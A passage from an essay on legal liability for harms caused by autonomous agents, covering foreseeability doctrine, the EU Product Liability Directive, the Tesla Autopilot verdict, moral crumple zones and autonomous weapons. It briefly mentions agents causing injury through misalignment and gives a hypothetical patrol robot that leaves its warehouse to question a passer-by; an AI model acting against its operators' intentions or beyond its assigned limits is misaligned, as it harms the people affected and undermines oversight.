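He is right that developers make a choice, but the alternatives are often worse than he suggests. A simple decision tree can't read doctors' notes and plan a week of operations, so the choice may be between an opaque agent and no agent. A developer who sells an opaque agent to a hospital has still made a choice, and it may be fair to make that developer pay when the agent hurts someone. But this would be fair even if nobody could have foreseen the harm, so the argument doesn't show that the harm was foreseeable.

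Abungu's main proposal is that judges deciding whether a developer owed a duty of care should treat an injury as foreseeable if an autonomous agent caused it through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (acting against people's intentions). In states that presume this duty but allow exceptions, Abungu would exempt developers only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a threat to national security. The heart patient's family would then reach a jury without having to show that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error.

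### The objection of unlimited liability

Any agent can malfunction, so under this proposal developers would owe a duty to everyone their agents might injure. Critics fear this would discourage useful products. Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, writing about negligence in general, argue that liability for unforeseeable harm also does little to make people more careful, because they don't know what to guard against.

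Abungu answers that his proposal covers only personal injuries, not financial losses, and that careful developers could still win on breach or proximate cause. He also argues that compensating victims matters even if it prevents no accidents, and that liability may push developers to build more transparent systems. This is a good answer to Esper and Keating. Some precautions, such as a fallback that works whatever the cause, protect against failures that nobody has listed.

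His reliance on juries is less reassuring. Jurors are supposed to judge a developer by what it knew or should have known at the time, but they also know that the patient died. In the flood experiment described earlier, instructions to counteract hindsight made no significant difference. If juries blame nearly every developer whose agent has hurt someone, the chance to prove that they were careful will give developers little protection.

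### Fault as missing tests and warnings

Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*, base fault on things that people can control even when they can't predict the machine: how thoroughly they test it and what they tell one another about its limits. They distinguish the developer of the underlying technology, the "procurer" who turns it into a product, and the user. They then describe four kinds of failure:

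- Syntactic: the machine misidentifies something. To a camera, a white ball under red light can look like a red ball.
- Semantic: the software doesn't capture what people meant. A robot told to patrol a warehouse might go outside to question a passer-by it has seen through the window.
- Testing: a necessary test is missing. The developer tried the robot only on moonless nights, and a full moon confuses it.
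- Warning: nobody told the user about a danger that the user could have avoided.

In 2015, a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to help her. Smart and colleagues suggest that the designers may not have thought of people sleeping on floor mats, which is more common in Asia than in Europe or America. Under their theory, a court could ask whether the developer told the seller that the robot might not detect hair, and whether the seller told the developer how its customers slept, since each may have had only part of the information needed to predict the accident.

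Smart and colleagues conclude that only "unknown unknowns" are truly unforeseeable for the people who build and sell robots. They also hold that if drivers can't stay alert enough to take over from a car, a warning isn't enough, and the carmaker must find a design that doesn't depend on them. They admit that nobody can test every condition and leave open which tests matter most, so a court would still have to decide how much testing was enough.

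### Foreseeability as a calculation

In *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025) call for software that works out whether an event was foreseeable. They say that manufacturers run simulations to set limits on variables such as speed, and treat events within those limits as foreseeable. A company that had never simulated a child running after a ball could then call an accident involving one unforeseeable.

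They propose to use a formula from negligence law instead. An event counts as foreseeable if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of preventing the harm, P is its probability and L is the loss it would cause.

In their example, a self-driving car hits a child who has run into the road after a ball. On a quiet street, three seconds before the crash, they put the chance of a death at 60%, of a serious injury at 25% and of no accident at 15%. With American estimates of what crashes cost, the expected loss is

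0.60 × $1,869,000 + 0.25 × $162,000 + 0.15 × $7,100 = $1,162,965.

Slowing down and stopping has a burden of only 28,000, so the accident was foreseeable. On a busy highway, the vehicle behind would hit a car that stopped suddenly, which raises the burden to 1,878,000. This exceeds the expected loss of $868,190 two seconds before the crash, so the accident there was unforeseeable.

The highway result reveals a problem because the calculation includes a 45% chance of a death, so a death was evidently foreseeable. The formula instead shows that braking would have done more harm than good. That matters for breach, which is where Abungu places these factors.

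The highway burden also seems to be based on the assumption that braking is almost certain to kill someone in the car. If the chance of such a death were 40%, the burden would fall to about 757,000, and the accident would count as foreseeable even though nobody knew anything more about the child. Kraus and colleagues present their method as a research programme with many open problems, including which moment before a crash to use.

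### Liability without fault

Courts can avoid much of this argument by applying strict liability, under which a maker pays for the harm its product causes even if the maker was careful. Smart and colleagues find the case for strict liability compelling in some settings. Victims receive compensation without having to prove fault, and the maker can spread the cost over all its customers through the price.

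The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces a 1985 directive, sets common rules for compensating people harmed by defective products. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, makers are liable regardless of fault, and the new rules cover AI and other software. The preamble published by the Council of the EU says that victims had struggled to gather evidence as products became more complex. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* explains that courts may therefore presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, unless the maker proves otherwise.

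Foreseeability still matters as a defence, because a maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale or while it was still under the maker's control. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1997, under the old directive, that makers are judged against the most advanced accessible knowledge, regardless of what they actually knew. Individual countries may remove this defence.

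This is close to the difference between a failure that nobody foresaw and one that nobody could have foreseen. The hospital agent's developer would probably lose, because programmers have long known that missing data cause errors. The maker of the drone whose glue reacted with a new roof coating would have a good defence for the first crash, since no laboratory had described the reaction, but a much weaker one for any drone it sold after investigators had explained that crash. If a maker keeps control of a product through software updates, knowledge that emerges after the sale can also count against it.

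Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the rules, which apply to products that go on the market from about that date. According to the law firm Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had adopted them by September, and twelve others had draft laws. Baird (2026) lists seven more, including France, Austria and Ireland, that had taken first steps but not published a draft. Older products stay under the old rules, so courts will apply both sets of rules for years.

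### Misuse that a maker should expect

Makers also have to consider how people might misuse a product. The EU's AI Act defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to assess the risks of such misuse beforehand. A driver who stops watching the road because the car steers well is an example of foreseeable human behaviour.

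In 2025, an American jury had to decide who was responsible for a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and looked down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla knew drivers would stop paying attention and still let them use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been pressing the accelerator. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

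Earlier that year, a Florida appeals court had ruled that the family of Jeremy Banner, who died in a crash while using Autopilot, could not seek punitive damages from Tesla. The two crashes happened less than two months apart, so Tesla's engineers knew roughly the same things at the time of each.

Rulings like these show how courts divide a loss, but they are poor evidence of what engineers could have known. A civil jury need only find that a claim is more likely true than not, and the 33% is a judgement about blame, not foresight. Under strict liability, a maker can lose even if nobody could have predicted the harm. It can also win because the victim's lawyers never found the document that would have proved their case. Trial evidence, such as internal emails and vehicle logs, usually reveals more about foresight than the verdict does.

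### Blaming the nearest person

The Tesla jury divided the blame, but often most of it falls on whoever was closest to the controls. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. They take the blame for a failure they only partly controlled, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of her main cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and a pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane slowed until its wings no longer held it up. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up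 and had begun to replace them. Investigators listed several causes, including training and the feedback the pilots received, but American headlines focused on the pilots.

Press coverage of Three Mile Island similarly stressed human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator. Elish also suggests that other drivers may have taken too much of the blame for rear-ending Google's early self-driving cars, since the cars' unusual caution may have contributed to the crashes.

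Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave at least six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. Elish explains that the accidents came to light slowly, after inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault, and that the operators could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned.

Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability, and a few famous cases can't show how common the pattern is. The people in those cases also made real mistakes. But the criminal case in Tempe followed the pattern. Within days of the crash, the police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and in 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for charging the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had been watching a television show, so it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible.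 Nobody at Uber faced charges for switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking or for leaving her alone in the car.

### What a commander must foresee

Criminal law sets a stricter test for military commanders. Under the law of armed conflict, a commander is responsible for a subordinate's war crime if he knew or should have known it was about to happen and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. Scherer points out that the commander must have had information that warned him of that type of violation, so general foreseeability is not enough.

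In Scherer's example, an officer in the Yemeni city of Sana'a orders an autonomous weapon to strike snipers' positions. The weapon has learned from fighting in the Caucasus what kinds of house snipers use, and it fires at one that looks similar, killing ten civilians. Soldiers who knew the area would have realised that glare from a glass building made the house a poor position for a sniper. The three officers involved had all used this model before without incident, so they had no warning. Their clean record helps them in court, though it was weak evidence of how the weapon would behave in a different city.

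Scherer argues that a commander would need to know both how a weapon model works and what the particular weapon had learned in earlier battles, and he concludes that the law needs new or heavily amended rules. An army could make this easier for the commander by stopping all learning before deployment, so that every weapon of the same model behaves alike and experience with one applies to the rest. Someone would still have to program the weapons to handle conditions such as glare.
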